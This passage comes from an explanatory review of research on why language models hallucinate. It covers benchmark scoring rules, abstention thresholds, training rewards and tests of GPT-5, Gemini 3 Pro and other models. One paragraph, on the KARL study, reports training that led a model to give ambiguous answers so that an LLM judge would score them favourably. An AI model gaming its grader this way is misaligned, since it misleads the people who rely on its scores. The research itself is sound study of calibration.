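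Kalai and colleagues also switched from penalizing wrong answers to rewarding abstentions. In the 2026 scheme, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. They find this easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure. The incentives are the same, because subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty scheme's scores of 1, 0 and −*L*.

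### Objections to the repair

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should reject an input rather than risk an error. American mathematics contests, Indian entrance exams such as the JEE, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE have used penalties for wrong answers or partial credit for blanks. Cheng-Kuang Wu's research group had already put explicit penalties into prompts for language models. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the plan to put stated penalties into mainstream benchmarks, which depends on the people who run them. The SAT and GRE have since dropped their rules, which suggests that such rules may not last even where examiners adopt them.

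Chatbot users rarely state a threshold, and a model could do well on every open-rubric test yet still guess when they don't. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. They suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model recognises the stakes without being told, though it is hard to put numbers on different harms. At least one model already has a default policy for when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained less often the more confident it was, even though the instructions gave no threshold.

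Stating a threshold also doesn't ensure that a model uses it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open rubrics on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With this instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offer of abstention and hardly at all to the threshold.

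The choice between penalizing errors and rewarding abstention may matter in practice. Kalai and colleagues saw similar results with both in a small comparison. But Moon reports that *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to encourage abstention without retraining the model, found a much stronger response to rewards than to penalties.

These results don't undermine the case for open rubrics, which are meant to give developers a reason to train an ability that models lack. But they mean that a high abstention rate is poor evidence of behavioural calibration. Moon recommends also checking which questions the model answers and whether its decisions change with the threshold. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answers it at 0.9, it can't be applying the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right.

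Wei Xing objected on commercial grounds in The Conversation in September 2025 that frequent abstention may drive users away and that measuring uncertainty takes computing power. Open rubrics help a little with the first problem, because a company that wants bolder answers can set a lower threshold. But if customers prefer a confident guess, no benchmark can remove the company's incentive to encourage guessing.

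Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori. Deciding whether to answer is harder when the model has partial knowledge. Their method for reducing hallucinations in the Nature paper generates two answers and then asks the model whether they agree, which takes three calls to the model instead of one.

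Correct, wrong and abstain are also crude categories. If a model is asked for Kalai's birthday, answering "sometime in autumn" is more helpful than abstaining, but that answer doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" and defend it as better than a false dichotomy. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes similar three-way scoring but restricts it to tests with discrete answers, so how to score long-form writing remains open.

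Models can exploit vague boundaries between the categories too. *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to abstain, found that training encouraged ambiguous responses when a language model alone sorted responses into the three categories. This judge could count an ambiguous response as correct if it contained the right answer and as uncertain if it didn't. The researchers solved this by first searching for set phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

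The right penalty may also be lower for some of the benchmarks in the survey. Kalai and colleagues name SWE-bench as a candidate for confidence targets, but Artificial Analysis argues that attempts that might fail are useful in coding, whereas a model should never make up facts. A programmer can often catch a bad patch by running tests, but a reader can't check a false birthday as quickly. Some bad patches pass the tests, so this argument supports lowering the penalty but not removing it.

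### Do leaderboards shape training?

The least certain step in the argument is the claim that leaderboards shape the models themselves. Observation 1 describes a test-taker that maximises its score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers push models towards this behaviour by using benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they do not measure the effect in either version of the paper. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

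Ravikumar separates three places where an incentive could act: the reward used in training, the scores used to choose which model to release, and decisions about the finished product. A binary benchmark affects the choice of model. It affects training directly only if developers also train on it, as some do with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools. This fits the idea that rewarding only right answers teaches a model always to produce something, but it is evidence about training rewards, not about leaderboards.

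Training can also favour confident answers for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and models trained on these ratings learn the same preference. This effect would continue even if every leaderboard adopted error penalties.

Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. He seems right that it isn't sufficient, given the other pressures, but the claim that it is necessary is harder to defend. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and the leading benchmarks were binary during that time. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, even though this lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Binary benchmarks evidently don't stop developers from reducing hallucinations,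 though they make the results look worse than they are. To measure how much the scoring matters, researchers would have to develop two models in the same way, except for choosing between candidate versions by accuracy for one and by penalised scores for the other, and then compare how often each states falsehoods.

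## Tests on trained models

Researchers have tested the first step of the explanation in controlled experiments. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (PNAS, February 2026), Miao and Kearns built training sets with monofact rates they chose and counted the false statements the trained models produced.

### Choosing how many facts appear once

Miao and Kearns started with word-pair models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a film fact listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They took true facts from the film database IMDb, repeated each a random number of times and drew 10,000 examples from this set. Changing the distribution of repeats changed the monofact rate. Each model then generated 10,000 statements without a prompt, as the 2023 theorem assumes. As the monofact rate increased from 0 to 100%, the hallucination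 rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

The direction of the relationship agrees with the theorem, but the slope does not test the bound. At a monofact rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 0.4. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate, but Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality. Word-pair models can also err because they choose the year from the genre alone, which lets them mix up parts of different films even when every fact is common. Models that look further back hallucinated less but showed the same relationship between monofact rate and hallucination.

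Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models, each with under a billion parameters, on 10,000 synthetic biographies that gave details such as a person's birth date, hometown and employer. Lower monofact rates again led to less hallucination.

They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a few training examples. In the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The theorem allows for this because its bound subtracts miscalibration. Accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. The same late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure may not apply to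 those chatbots.

Miao and Kearns controlled how often facts were repeated in the training data, so their experiments show that this frequency affects hallucination in these models. The experiments can't isolate the effect of facts seen exactly once, because a dataset with fewer of those also has fewer distinct facts overall. Uzunoglu and colleagues separated the number of one-time examples from the number of distinct items when they trained gpt-oss-20b, a much larger open model, to propose chemical formulas. They kept the number of distinct chemical systems (combinations of elements) at 5,000 while raising the share of examples whose system appears only once from 0 to 40%. The model then found more correct formulas that were absent from its training data, but this test didn't measure hallucinations. In another test, which did not hold the number of systems fixed, correct new formulas and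 hallucinations both increased.

Kalai and Vempala reviewed the PNAS paper, and the Nature paper cites it as largely corroborating the theory. They know the theorem well, but they also had a stake in the result. The small, synthetic settings are a bigger reason for caution. The theorem describes pretraining, but neither research group varied the monofact rate while pretraining a large model.

### The SimpleQA experiment

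To test the argument about scoring, Kalai and colleagues asked whether benchmark scores would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In their method, a model produces two answers to a question, gives the first if it judges that they agree, and otherwise abstains. They tested it in February 2026 on four frontier models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The prompt contained only the question under the closed rubric, and also stated the credit for abstaining under the open rubric.

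The table gives each model's mean score without the method, then with it. *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
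| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate under the closed rubric. The method cut the error rate from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it.

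That loss of accuracy is almost inevitable, because the method only ever replaces answers with abstentions. At *L* = 1 the method raised scores under both rubrics, so a penalty would have favored the method even if the model had not been told about it. Open rubrics therefore make the difference only at *L* = 0, where the open-rubric method raised scores by 0.01 or 0.02. But at *L* = 0 that method follows a different procedure, in which the prompt tells the model never to abstain and the model picks the better of its two answers. Picking the better answer might have raised accuracy under the closed rubric too, but Kalai and colleagues did not try it there. In their defense, a system can tell which of the two procedures to use only if the rubric is open.

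The experiment shows which methods the scores reward. It doesn't show that developers respond to those rewards.

Stating the rubric in the prompt also changed the models' behavior even without the method. At *L* = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But without the method, all four models still scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A score below zero at *L* = 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

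Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models, and here the rubric reversed the ranking.

| Model and rubric | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, open, *L* = 0 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, open, *L* = 0 | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate rose by 55.9. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of its answers under the closed rubric. It had evidently been abstaining on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini doesn't show why GPT-5-mini abstains so much more, because the two models differ in many other ways.

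### Do models heed stated penalties?

Other researchers have also found that models respond too little to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts offered "I don't know" as a response and stated penalties for wrong answers. One penalty was 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. According to Moon, who reviewed this and similar work, the penalties increased abstention, but by less than they should have. In another experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a confidence threshold of 10%.

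A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to its estimate. To separate these explanations, Moon showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and asked whether to give it. A model that applies the threshold would give this answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%.

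Moon scored models on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The 12 versions of small open models averaged 0.04, while two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made them abstain only about three percentage points more often.

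The small models had usable information about their own accuracy. Moon asked each one whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using known answers, and let a separate program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves and the prompt offered "I abstain", they answered 7%. The program had an advantage because the adjustment used known answers from the same set of questions. When the adjustment was based on one trivia dataset and the program was tested on another, it did worse than the models' own decisions.

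### Training with abstention rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that rewards can cause guessing. They trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning method and changed only the reward. The binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward was the same except that an abstention scored 0. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, first for models working from memory and then for models supplied with retrieved documents. Each cell shows the hallucination rate, then accuracy.

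| Model | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, memory | 53.1% / 32.1% | 63.3% / 36.7% | 20.5% / 31.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, memory | 61.4% / 22.7% | 70.6% / 28.6% | 12.9% / 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 54.1% / 37.7% | 47.7% / 52.2% | 18.8% / 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, documents | 46.5% / 38.6% | 50.1% / 47.9% | 14.6% / 37.6% |

The binary reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero. Hallucination rates were 29 to 58 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the binary reward, but accuracy was also 6 to 10 points lower.

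Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. For Llama with retrieved documents, raising this reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 lowered the hallucination rate on one set of questions from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 33.7% over the same range. These results show that training rewards affect guessing, at least in models of this size, but not how strongly leaderboards influence the rewards developers choose.

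A fixed reward trains a model to only one level of caution. Wu and colleagues tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to vary its caution by stating a different threshold with each training question and setting the penalty to match. The model ignored the threshold and abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. They had more success when they trained it to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. On hard mathematics problems, a right answer then received higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% after ordinary training, and accuracy did not fall. The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA, where the figure rose from 56% before training to 70%, although the model could answer only about 6% of the questions correctly.

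*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier failure to how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, each abstention then counts as +1 and each error as −1, whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 9. The division therefore removes the size of the penalty, which is what distinguishes one threshold from another.

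He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep large penalties from destabilizing training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, below the 90% that the higher threshold requires. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. When they restored the division, the model stopped responding to the threshold, which supports their diagnosis.

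The gains were uneven, however. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the new training reduced the average amount by which the model's answers fell short of the requested accuracy from 26 percentage points to 9. On a revised version of SimpleQA, which tests rare facts, the theory's central case, the shortfall fell only from 39 points to 38.

Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to more than 90%.

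### How a model decides whether to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible first word. The researchers compared the highest score for a word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest score for any other word. In 97.6% of cases, this comparison correctly predicted whether the model would abstain.

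The scores also contained information about whether a question was answerable, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and found that typically about 5% of the components mattered to the decision. Components that favored answering were more common in the earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

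Strengthening the components that favored abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. These interventions show that the components affect the decision, though their roles aren't simple opposites. Even removing the components that favored answering made the models answer more often, because those components had helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the relevant components decided correctly whether to answer 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

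This supports the view that a model can have information about its own limits and still guess. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what a stranger's birthday is. They also studied only post-trained models, so we can't tell from their results whether binary grading produced the imbalance.

### Deployed models under penalized scoring

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a net score that equals the closed-rubric score at *L* = 1. On SimpleQA, this score is −0.05 for GPT-5-mini and −0.56 for o4-mini, although o4-mini has the higher accuracy. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring, multiplied by 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero.

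These scores compare models that differ in size, data and training, so they can't isolate the effect of grading. They also combine a model's accuracy with its tendency to abstain. Gemini 3 Pro gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, about 28% compared with 21%, but its net score was far higher, at 0.43, because it answered many more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. On SimpleQA, that rate is 25% for GPT-5-mini and nearly 100% for Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini.
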